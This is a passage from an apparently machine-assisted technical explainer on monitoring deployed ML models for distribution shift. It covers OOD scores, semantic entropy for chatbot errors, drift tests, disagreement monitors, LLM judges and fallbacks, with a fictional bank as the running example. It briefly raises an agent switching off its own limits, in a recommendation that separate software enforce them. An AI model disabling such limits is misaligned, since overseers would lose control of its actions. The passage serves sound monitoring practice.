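$$\frac{\Pr(\text{new}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{familiar}\mid x)}\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid\text{new})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}$$

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values that follow a normal distribution around 0 and new ones that follow a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same likelihood because they are equally rare among familiar cases. But the ratio on the right is $e^{2x-2}$, which is about 0.002 at −2 and 7.4 at 2, so 2 is about 3,000 times stronger evidence of a new case than −2. To use the ratio, the bank would have to know what the new cases look like.

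### Better results on very different inputs

The scores often work in practice despite these objections. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against several collections of new images. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, then the share of new images accepted at the 95% threshold.

| | Wild species (iNaturalist) | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.938 / 30% | 0.849 / 50% | 0.623 / 90% |
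| Energy | 0.942 / 26% | 0.889 / 39% | 0.704 / 85% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.433 / over 99% | 0.706 / 84% | 0.712 / 84% |
| Wang and colleagues' own score | 0.954 / 27% | 0.957 / 17% | 0.784 / 72% |

Their own score measures how much of an input's features lies in the directions that the classifier's last layer uses most. It improved the results, but no score did well on ImageNet-O, which is deliberately hard because its makers kept images that a network of this type labels with high confidence. The Mahalanobis score was worse than chance on wild species, so a method with a good reputation can still fail on a particular kind of input.

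Results can differ even when the network, score and image collection have the same names. Li and colleagues report that MSP with a ResNet-50 accepted 70% of iNaturalist images, compared with 30% here. The two teams may have used different images or differently trained copies of the network.

*CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patients' survival, found that a change in the imaging process can raise the predicted risk and with it the logits. Scores that treat large logits as a sign of familiarity can then rank the changed scans as more familiar than ordinary ones.

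### When detection is possible in principle

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detection is impossible under several sets of conditions and identifies what a problem must satisfy to be solvable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that detection can succeed in more cases than earlier theory suggested. They call detection learnable if, given enough familiar examples, a program can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate.

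A program can't always learn to detect new inputs, even if they never coincide with familiar ones. If the two can lie arbitrarily close together, countless boundaries between them fit any finite set of examples. Detection becomes learnable if every new input lies more than some known distance $d$ from every possible familiar one. The program can then accept anything within $d$ of a training example and refer the rest. It never accepts a new input, and it refers fewer familiar ones as it gets more examples. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can also work without a minimum distance if either kind of input is spread smoothly enough, with no sudden jumps in density.

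These results are consistent with the experiment with the dogs. Photographs of dogs and cats may be well separated as images, but their features overlapped in a network whose training didn't require it to separate them. The method can also need too many examples. If one numerical field spans ten times the distance $d$, a handful of well-placed examples covers it. With twenty such fields, covering every combination would take more than $10^{20}$ examples, though real data fill only a small part of that space.

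### Finding errors instead of novelty

A bank usually cares more about whether a message's label is wrong than whether the message is new. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose judging a check by how many wrong outputs it discards. They found that very good results at detecting new inputs can give a false impression of safety.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 900 are ordinary, and the classifier gets 45 of them wrong. Another 80 are in unfamiliar slang, and it gets 8 wrong. The last 20 fit none of its classes, so all 20 labels are wrong. A perfect novelty detector would refer the 100 unusual messages and catch 28 of the 73 errors. The other 72 messages it referred would have the right label.

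*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a classifier usually gets even some of its training cases wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision systems for landing aircraft, also treats novelty as at best a rough proxy for error.

The best score depends on the goal. Energy beat MSP at detecting new images in all three columns of the table above. But when Liu and colleagues tried to predict which video clips a network had mislabelled, MSP did better on three of four datasets and the two scores were nearly equal on the fourth. The largest gap was an AUROC of 0.873 for MSP against 0.801 for energy. A possible reason is that a near-tie between the top two classes lowers MSP but can raise the negative energy. With logits of (4, 3.9, 0), MSP falls to 52%, but the negative energy is 4.65, higher than the 4.07 for the clear case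 of (4, 1, 0), because the second large logit adds to it.

Methods that predict a classifier's errors can also miss some. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises tests of these methods that leave out familiar classes whose appearance has changed. *TrustLoRA* (2025) finds that such changes make it harder both to spot wrong labels and to tell known classes from new ones. A dirty camera can therefore make both the classifier and the check on it less reliable.

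### Semantic entropy for generated text

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, so a check on its answers has to construct one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges.
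3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The simplest version takes the share of answers in each group as its probability, which works even if the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{c}P(c)\ln P(c)$$

If five answers give a withdrawal fee of \$3, three give \$5 and two say it is free, the result is

$$-(0.5\ln0.5+0.3\ln0.3+0.2\ln0.2)=1.03\ \text{nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, and ten with the same meaning give 0, however differently they are worded.

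Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. A classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal values also scored 0.69, and did worse when the questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no such training, which is an advantage if customers start asking about something new.

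The method can group answers incorrectly. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, it treated them as different and raised a false alarm. Generating and comparing ten answers also takes a lot of computation, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes an estimate that needs less.

The more serious limit, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the assistant gives the old interest rate of 4% in 95% of its replies, ten answers will all agree about 60% of the time, giving an entropy of 0. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same objection, using an example of five identical wrong answers, and proposes using the logits as well. That may help with some consistent errors, but a rate cut doesn't change the logits for "4%".

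Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on science and trivia questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers to the same question all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, against 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since they had selected errors with no variation. A more informative result is that every other method they tried also did worse on self-consistent errors, including classifiers trained on the model's internal values. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones. If that pattern continues, semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

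A second model can help detect errors that one model makes consistently. When one model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a classifier trained on a second model's internal values. But two models whose training text ends before the rate cut are likely to both give the old rate of 4%.

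### Which changes appear in a single input

| Change | Example | Can a check on one input notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift to values outside the training data | Incomes arrive in cents | Often, with a distance score, while MSP may rise instead |
| A new class | The widow's message | Sometimes, if the learned features set it apart |
| Covariate shift within the familiar range | More students apply for loans | No, because each student looks familiar |
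| Label shift | An infection becomes rarer | No, because each patient looks familiar |
| Pure concept shift | Default risk doubles, or the interest rate changes | No, because the same input gets the same score as before |

The same is true of an agent's inputs. A case file with two credits for one payment might look unfamiliar, but a single date in the card network's new format can look ordinary. Detecting the new format, or the extra students, requires testing a whole batch of inputs together.

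## Checking whether the incoming data as a whole has changed

To detect a change such as a rise in student applicants, the bank has to compare a batch of recent cases with older ones. The simplest comparisons need only the inputs or the model's scores, but the bank can't use them to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. To estimate harm, it needs either further assumptions or true answers for some cases.

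### The population stability index

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts cases into bands, for example by score, and compares each band's old share $p_i$ with its new share $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

When the bank's advertising moved the mix of low and high scores from 80/20 to 60/40, the index was

$$(0.6-0.8)\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}+(0.4-0.2)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}=0.058+0.139\approx0.196$$

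By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves a closer look, and anything higher is a major change. When every borrower's default risk doubled, the scores stayed at 80/20, so the index was 0. A label shift that doubled the default rate would raise the share of high scores only from 20% to 21.3%, for an index of about 0.001. The advertising left the model's probabilities as accurate as before, but its index was by far the highest of the three, near the top of the middle range.

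The rule of thumb is also the same for every batch size. Two batches from the same population differ a little by chance. With $B$ bands and $n$ cases in each batch, this difference alone gives an average index of about $2(B-1)/n$. For ten bands and 100 cases, that is nearly 0.2, as much as the advertising caused. For 10,000 cases, it is about 0.002.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test takes the size of the batches into account. It calculates the p-value, which is how often two batches from the same population would differ at least as much as these two do. The usual rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%. With 10,000 applications, the share of high scores has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so a rise of 1.3 points is more than three standard errors. A test would detect the label shift that barely moved the index, but it would also raise an alarm for a harmless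 rise in riskier applicants.

The right test depends on the data:

- For categories, such as the labels a classifier assigns, the chi-squared test compares the counts in each category.
- For a single number, such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value at which the shares of old and new cases below it differ most.
- For many numbers at once, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) converts each case into a list of features and measures the distance between the two batches' averages. The software then shuffles the cases into two random groups, perhaps 999 times, and counts how often the random groups are at least as far apart.
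- A domain classifier learns to tell old cases from new ones on half of the data, and the software tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. If it is right on 550 of 1,000 cases, chance is an unlikely explanation, with a p-value of about 0.1%.

Testing each field separately misses changes in how fields combine. If young applicants start to report high incomes and older ones low incomes, the distributions of age and income could both stay the same. MMD or a domain classifier could detect this, given enough cases.

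In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared such tests on two standard image collections. They added noise to some images, removed images of one class, and made other artificial changes, then ran the tests on batches of 10 to 10,000 images. The best approach overall was to run the images through an already trained classifier and test its outputs. This reduces a small colour photograph from 3,072 numbers to ten probabilities, which leaves far less random variation to hide a change. However, this approach misses any change that doesn't affect those ten probabilities.

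Rabanser and colleagues also suggested a way to check whether a detected change is harmful. A person labels the cases that the domain classifier is most confident are new, then compares those labels with the model's predictions. This can reveal a serious problem with little labelling, but the cases aren't a random sample, so their error rate isn't a reliable estimate for the whole batch. Researchers still use these methods, although later experiments found that tests on outputs often miss harmful changes when the batch is small.

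### Chest X-rays at the start of the pandemic

A test on real hospital data shows how poorly changes in the inputs can match changes in accuracy. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their classifier checked each X-ray for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier one, using MMD on both the images and the classifier's outputs.

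The test detected a change when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, though with a delay, and another when the first wave ended. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly level throughout. The test therefore revealed a change, obvious to radiologists, that a hospital watching only the AUC would have missed, but relying only on the test might have led the hospital to stop using a classifier that still worked.

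The steady AUC is less reassuring than it looks. The labelling scheme for the 14 findings predates COVID-19, so the AUC doesn't measure whether the classifier recognised the new disease. The "true" labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and that software can also lose accuracy when the reports change. The AUC is also an average over the 14 findings, so it can hide a loss of accuracy on one of them. Kore and colleagues found that scores for individual findings were more sensitive to changes in the patients, but also much noisier.

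The test also needed large batches. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, batches of 500 X-rays never gave a p-value below 10%. With 4,000 X-rays, the p-value fell below 5%, but only after they added 40% more male patients. A large hospital might take 4,000 X-rays in days, while a small one might need months.

The test's sensitivity also varied between patient groups. It detected the change when 5% of a batch came from extra patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients over 65. Part of the difference may be that the same addition changes a small group's share more. When extra patients make up 5% of the batch, the share of young patients rises from 6% to about 11%, whereas the share of older patients rises only from 62% to 64%. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the test also detected extra inpatients more easily than extra outpatients,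 although inpatients were the larger group.

### Changes that a classifier ignores

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes that were certain to do no harm. The last layer of their chest X-ray networks computes the logits $z$ from 1,024 features $h$ as $z=Wh+b$. If a change $\delta$ to the features satisfies $W\delta=0$, then

$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b$$

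and the logits stay the same, however large $\delta$ is. With far more features than outputs, there are over a thousand independent directions in which the features can move without any effect. The researchers made six such changes. A test on the features raised an alarm every time, and a test on the logits never did.

They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and lower resolution. The test on the features raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the logits in 52%. In a further experiment with two other networks, the researchers shifted the logits directly, which made the probabilities less accurate. The test on the logits detected the four largest of the six shifts, while the test on the features missed all six. The higher alarm rate on the altered X-rays therefore doesn't show that the features are better to monitor.

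In Badea and colleagues' study, the distance that the average probabilities had moved was the best predictor of a worse Brier score, which is the average squared gap between probability and outcome. But it predicted a fall in AUC less well than assuming the average damage from other alterations did. The study was limited because the alterations were artificial and the two main networks had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance.

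### Looking for harm through disagreement

Some newer methods are designed to raise an alarm only when a change is likely to reduce accuracy. Many different models can fit the same training data equally well, so these methods compare such models' predictions on the new cases. If the predictions match, the training data probably covers those cases. If they differ, the training data isn't enough to determine the answers, and the deployed model may be wrong.

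*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns this idea into a test called Detectron. It trains a second classifier to match the correct labels on the training data but contradict the deployed classifier as often as possible on the new batch. Each contradiction counts for $1/(m+1)$ in a batch of $m$ cases, so together they count for less than one correct label on the training data. Detectron then does the same with a batch of familiar cases and compares the two rates of contradiction. It works with very small batches, but someone has to keep the training data and train new classifiers for every check.

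D3M, the label-free monitor from Nguyen and colleagues, avoids both requirements. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developers give the classifier a last layer that produces a range of plausible logits for each input instead of a single set. The deployed model's label is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** The software draws many batches of familiar cases. For each batch, it samples many alternative sets of labels from the plausible logits, counts how often each set differs from the deployed model's labels, and stores the highest rate.
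3. **Deploy.** The software computes the same highest rate for a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if that rate is above, say, 90% of the stored ones.

Suppose the highest rate is at most three labels in ten for 90% of the familiar batches. If the highest rate for a new batch reaches six in ten, the software raises an alarm. The method needs no true answers after training.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three changes known to reduce accuracy: lymph-node slides from other hospitals, heart patients from other hospitals, and a newly collected set of photographs. Each cell shows the share of trials with an alarm, first for batches of 10 cases and then for batches of 50. The target false-alarm rate was 10% for every test.

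| | Lymph-node slides | Heart patients | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on model outputs | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% |
| Detectron | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% |
| D3M | 89% / 99% | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% |

With ten slides, the test on outputs was hardly better than a random alarm, while D3M and Detectron worked well. D3M was much less dependable on the heart data. With 50 patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs that differed only in their random numbers, so the same procedure could give one hospital a good monitor and another a nearly useless one. A domain classifier, the older method, did best on that data, with a detection rate of 98%.

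A monitor should also not raise alarms over harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to records from later six-month periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, performance dropped, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

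### What the disagreement methods assume

D3M and Detectron both assume that the same input still has the same true answer, which is consistent with the earlier argument that inputs alone can't reveal a pure concept shift. When default risk doubles, for example, the models disagree no more than before. Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without labels. A label shift can also cause an alarm, since it usually changes the inputs, but the alarm doesn't show which of the two shifts occurred.

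The theory behind D3M needs more than that assumption. For a yes-or-no classifier with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on familiar data, the proof that more disagreement means lower accuracy has two further conditions. The old and new input distributions may differ by at most $\kappa$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rate of disagreement with some other accurate model must rise by at least

$$2(\kappa+\epsilon)$$

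These conditions can't both hold unless $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ are zero, because no rate can rise by more than $\kappa$ between two distributions that differ by at most $\kappa$. The proof does support the reverse claim, that if accuracy falls and the family of models includes one that is always right, at least one accurate model disagrees more than before. The evidence that an alarm means lower accuracy therefore comes only from the experiments.

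### Buying a few true answers

A random sample of recent cases with true answers can reveal any kind of shift that raises the error rate, including a pure concept shift. The sample can be fairly small if the rise is large. Suppose the bank's message classifier normally mislabels 5% of messages, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of messages it needs is about

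$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}+0.842\sqrt{0.10\times0.90}}{0.10-0.05}\right)^2\approx150$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The formula is an approximation, and the exact chances differ slightly because errors come in whole numbers. If the bank raises an alarm at 13 or more errors in 150 messages, the chance of a false alarm is 4% and the chance of detecting the rise is 75%. A clerk who checks a message in two minutes would need five hours to check all 150.

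Detecting a smaller rise with the same certainty takes many more messages, about 3,100 for a rise from 5% to 6%. For loans, the bank can't buy the answers, because nobody yet knows who will default next year.

The sample also has to be drawn at random from current cases. Suppose a hospital's classifier is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women, and each month staff check its results for 90 men and 10 women because that was once the mix of patients. They measure an error rate of 6.5%. If the mix reverses, the true error rate rises to 18.5%, but the fixed sample still gives 6.5%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that monitoring the inputs is worthwhile even when staff regularly compare the classifier's answers with the true ones, since a change in the inputs can show that the sampling plan is out of date.

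### A language model as a judge

A second model can make a small sample of true answers more precise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a method that combines many cheap, possibly wrong judgements with a few reliable ones. Suppose a language model judges 2,000 of the bank assistant's replies and marks 6% as wrong. Staff grade another 100 at random and find 9 wrong, of which the judge had marked 5, and the judge marked no others. The judge therefore missed errors in 4% of replies, and the corrected estimate is 6% + 4% = 10%. In symbols,

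$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i\big)$$

where $\tilde\ell$ is 1 if the judge marks a reply as wrong and $\ell$ is 1 if staff do. The first sum covers the $N$ replies that only the judge has seen, and the second covers the $n$ that staff have graded too. In this example the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the 100 staff grades alone. Staff would have had to grade about 200 replies to get the same precision without the judge.

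The judge can lose accuracy as well. Its provider may update it, or it may rely on the same outdated interest rate as the assistant. Suppose an update makes the judge miss more errors, and it now marks only 2% of replies as wrong. If staff still find 9 errors in 100 replies and the judge catches 1 of them, the correction grows to 8 points, and the estimate is again 10%. The judge now adds very little precision, but it doesn't bias the result. This works only if staff keep grading new replies, because reusing the old correction of 4 points would give an estimate of 6%. Staff also have to grade correctly, which in the interest-rate example means looking up the current rate.

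The full method repeats the estimate at every step and adjusts how much weight the judge gets, based on how useful it has been so far. It raises an alarm when the average error since launch is clearly above the original error plus a chosen tolerance. The *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* experiments used one true answer and 15 unlabelled cases at each step:

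| | Images with increasing noise | Language model given harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm with true answers and a second model | About step 760 | About step 500 |
| Alarm with true answers only | About step 800 | About step 530 |

The second model shortened the delay by about a fifth in the image test and an eighth in the language test. A monitor without any true answers raised no alarm during the image test. Better judges helped more. On the language task, the average alarm came at about step 450 with the strongest judge and step 509 with the weakest. The tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

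Averaging the error over the whole period since launch delays the detection of a change. Suppose the limit is 7% and the error jumps from 5% to 10%. If the jump happens at step 200, the average passes the limit 133 steps later. If it happens at step 1,000, the average takes 667 steps to pass the limit, because it includes more low-error steps from before the jump.

### Repeated tests and ignored alarms

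A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable if the bank runs it once, but if the bank runs it every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{52}\approx93\%$, assuming independent weeks. If it tests 20 fields separately each week, it should expect 52 false alarms a year. The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 fields, a field raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.25%. This controls false alarms within one week, but it makes real changes harder to detect and doesn't account for repeating the tests every week. Prediction-powered monitoring does, because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the bank checks.

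Correct alarms can be a nuisance too. With a million records, a rise in the share of high scores from 20% to 20.1% is 2.5 standard errors, enough for an alarm but probably too small to matter. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, lists alert fatigue, in which staff get so many alarms that they stop responding, as one of three main difficulties that practitioners report. The review traces it to thresholds set without knowing what is normal for the business. For instance, a December peak in withdrawals will set off any test that compares December with November.

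### Broken data or a changed world

Even a correct and important alarm doesn't show why the data changed. In an example from Leest and colleagues, an online shop's records show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. The cause could be an advertising campaign for older shoppers, which is harmless and temporary. It could be a competitor's sale that has changed how younger users behave, in which case the model may need retraining. Or someone may have changed a database format and corrupted the records, in which case retraining would use faulty data. To find out, an engineer has to compare the alarm with error logs, marketing dates and market news.

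In later work on the music-streaming service, Leest and colleagues measured the error in estimates of the F1 score when the engineer assumes the wrong cause. One method, importance weighting, assumes that users have changed and gives more weight to old users who resemble the current ones. Another, optimal transport, assumes that only the records have changed and matches current records to old users with known outcomes. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

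| What really changed | Assume no change | Assume users changed | Assume records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A faulty database link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, assuming no change at all gave the smallest error.

Leest and colleagues propose recreating the observed changes on old data with known outcomes. If the logs show that the database link failed for half of the users, an engineer can set the activity counts of half of the old users to zero, run the model on them and measure how much accuracy it loses. The engineer also adjusts the mix of old users to match the current one, then compares the results with and without the fault. The difference is an estimate of how much a repair would help, so the company can fix the most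 damaging fault first. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the effect of the fault from that of the changed mix of users generally improved the estimates of both current accuracy and the benefit of a repair.

The method can recreate a fault only if logs record which links failed and for which users. Importance weighting also assumes that users with the same true activity leave as often as they used to. If a rival service halves its price, that assumption fails, and the company has to wait for subscribers to leave.

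## What a practitioner should do before and after a shift

An operator who learns that conditions have changed can act on that knowledge at once, even if every monitor still shows normal values. Acting quickly takes preparation, in this order:

1. Write down the conditions under which the evidence for the system holds, with an outside indicator for each one that could change.
2. Record baselines while the system works well.
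3. Decide how to get true answers, and note how late they arrive.
4. Have staff label a small random sample of cases continuously.
5. Set thresholds, name an owner and choose a fallback.

### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the written list of conditions (users, inputs, tools, environment) under which the evidence for a system holds. Pan and colleagues borrow the idea from reliability engineering and treat evidence as expired when those conditions change. "The classifier works well" is too vague because it includes no conditions to check. "The classifier's probabilities were accurate for loans made while the central bank's rate was between 0.5% and 4%" is better because anyone who reads the news can tell when it stops applying.

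| System | Condition | Outside indicator | Reason for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default classifier | Central bank rate of 0.5% to 4% | Rate announcements | A rate above 4% |
| Cash forecaster | Customers can use the same machines and branches as before | Rival banks' closure notices | A closure nearby |
| Customer-service assistant | The product documents are current | The bank's list of price changes | Any new price |
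| Dispute agent | The card network's date format and the bank's credit limit stay the same | Release notes and policy changes | Any change to either |
| Hospital sepsis model | Patients have diseases that occurred in the training data | Public-health notices | A new disease |

The indicators should come from outside the system's own data. A monitor that tracks only the inputs can't detect a pure concept shift, but a person who also reads the central bank's announcement could. The list contains only the changes somebody thought of, so the bank still needs a random sample of true answers to catch the others.

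### Baselines and true answers

If the bank doesn't measure its assistant's error rate until after a shift, it can't tell whether a rate of 8% is worse than usual. A useful baseline includes error rates by customer group and season, calibration or coverage, how often staff overrule the system, and a measure of use, such as the number of cases handled.

The baseline should also record how much the measure normally varies. Pan and colleagues analyse 479 occasions when four companies' self-driving test cars left autonomous mode in California between 2017 and 2019. For one company, Waymo, the number per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The variance of the monthly counts was about twice the value used in the usual formula. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the improvement could easily have been chance. With this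 extra variation, an alarm designed to go off in 5% of months with no real change would go off in about 12% of them.

For each system, the bank should also write down who supplies the true answer, how long that answer takes to arrive and which cases never get one. If clerks label ten randomly chosen messages every working day, after three weeks they will have the 150 or so needed to detect a doubling of the message classifier's errors. Complaints and pop-up surveys can't replace this labelling, because the customers who complain or respond aren't a random sample.

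The bank could learn whether rejected loan applicants would repay by approving a few at random, but it would probably lose money on them. On its usual terms, the bank loses an average of \$200 on an applicant with a 12% risk of default, so 100 such loans cost \$20,000. If the risk has doubled, they cost \$140,000. Lending to people who are likely to default can also harm them, so the bank should keep any such experiment small and set a limit on its losses.

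### Thresholds, an owner and the NIST workshops

Many practitioners are still unsure about these basics. For NIST AI 800-4, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. They report three problems that bear directly on silent degradation:

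- **Drift.** Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They also asked how to measure drift when operators keep intervening in response to the monitor.
- **Baselines.** Participants questioned whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction.
- **Ground truth.** Participants lacked high-quality sets of true answers against which to measure performance.

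Some participants didn't know what should happen after a monitor found an anomaly, or who had the authority to act. The publication leaves open how often to monitor. It collects experts' views, focusing on generative systems, so it is good evidence that these problems occur but doesn't measure how common they are or test any solutions.

For each measure, a bank can set its own thresholds, one that starts an investigation and a higher one that authorizes the owner to start the fallback without waiting for a meeting. The written rule should include the reason for each threshold and the conditions for returning to normal. In their review of monitoring, Leest and colleagues found that engineers often base such rules on individual judgement and record them only in chat messages or private notes, which makes them hard for other teams to reuse.

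### A sudden rise in interest rates

Suppose the central bank unexpectedly raises its rate from 3.5% to 5.5%, and the imaginary bank passes the increase on to its borrowers. The next morning, nobody has missed a payment because of it, applications look the same as before, and every statistical test gives a normal result. But the classifier learned from loans made at rates of up to 4%, and higher repayments leave borrowers with less money for everything else. Knowing about the rate rise can be reason enough to treat the classifier's predictions with caution, even before any statistic changes.

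The bank can calculate how much caution. Let $q$ be its estimate of the probability that every applicant's default risk has doubled, and let $\hat p$ be the classifier's score. The expected risk is then $\hat p(1+q)$, and with a break-even point of 10%, the bank should approve an applicant automatically only if

$$\hat p<\frac{10\%}{1+q}$$

An applicant with a score of 8% earns the bank \$200 on average if nothing has changed, but costs it \$600 if the risk has doubled. The bank should therefore stop automatically approving such applicants once $q$, the probability that the risk has doubled, is above 25%. An applicant with a score of 2% still earns the bank \$600 after a doubling, so the bank has no reason to stop all lending.

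The bank has to judge $q$, perhaps from what happened after earlier rate rises, and it may be wrong. But keeping the old cut-off amounts to setting $q$ to zero, which is also a judgement. The bank may want to be more careful than the formula suggests, because a rate rise affects all its loans at once, so losses on some won't be offset by gains on others.

The table shows what the bank might expect for all four systems.

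| | Default classifier | Cash forecaster | Customer-service assistant | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes first | Borrowers' repayments, then their default risk | How much cash customers withdraw | The true answers to questions about rates | The bank's own rules, if it tightens credit limits |
| Signal in the first day | The announcement, and repayments recalculated at the new rate | The announcement, and errors in the same direction at most machines | Wrong answers to test questions about rates | Test cases in which the agent uses an old limit |
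| Signal in the first month | More missed first payments | Too many outcomes outside the 90% ranges | Errors in the graded sample | More credits that clerks have to reverse |
| Signal in the first year | Default rates for each score | Errors at seasonal peaks, such as December | Errors on rarer topics | Card-network rulings and losses on credits |
| What stays normal | Input checks, response times and possibly the AUC | The width of the ranges, and at first the yearly average error | Fluency, response times and agreement between repeated answers | The share of cases completed and the number of tool errors |
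| Fallback | A lower cut-off, with more cases for loan officers | Wider ranges and a simple forecast from recent weeks | Rates taken directly from a database, and other rate questions sent to staff | No credit without a clerk's approval |

The assistant needs attention first, because some of its answers become false as soon as the new rate takes effect. Staff can check it within minutes by asking it a fixed set of questions whose current answers they know. The announcement may not affect the dispute agent unless the bank responds by lowering a credit limit.

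### What each response costs

| Response | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Customers get no answer | The system may not abstain on errors it makes confidently |
| Refer to a person | Staff time and delay | The person may lack the missing information too |
| Widen the range | Larger reserves | The central forecast may still be wrong |
| Use a simpler model | Lower accuracy in normal times | It may depend on the same outdated relation |
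| Cut permissions | Slower work and more approvals | The agent can still give staff wrong information |
| Stop | The whole benefit of the system | Staff may no longer be able to handle all the work |
| Retrain | Data, testing and time | The new cases may be few or unrepresentative |

Some of these costs are easy to estimate. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of the bank's monthly cash forecast tripled, which raised the upper limit of a sound 90% range by \$3.3 million. Holding that much extra cash costs about \$15,000 a month at 5.5% interest. The bank can compare this with the cost of empty machines.

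Pan and colleagues reasonably count abstaining as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer. But a system that always abstained would then look perfectly reliable, so the bank should report the share of questions the assistant declines alongside its error rate.

Pan and colleagues approximate an agent's risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Cutting the agent's permissions reduces the severity, so it helps even when nobody knows how far the probability has risen. Pan and colleagues recommend responses that increase with the danger, from recording more to pausing, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action, or isolating the system. A separate program should enforce the limits so that the agent can't switch them off.

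### When human review makes things worse

Referring cases to people carries some risk, because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the bank sends 1,000 decisions to reviewers, who correct 60% of the wrong ones and overturn 4% of the right ones.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers miss | 20 | 80 |
| Right decisions that reviewers overturn | 38 | 32 |
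| Wrong decisions after review | 58 | 112 |

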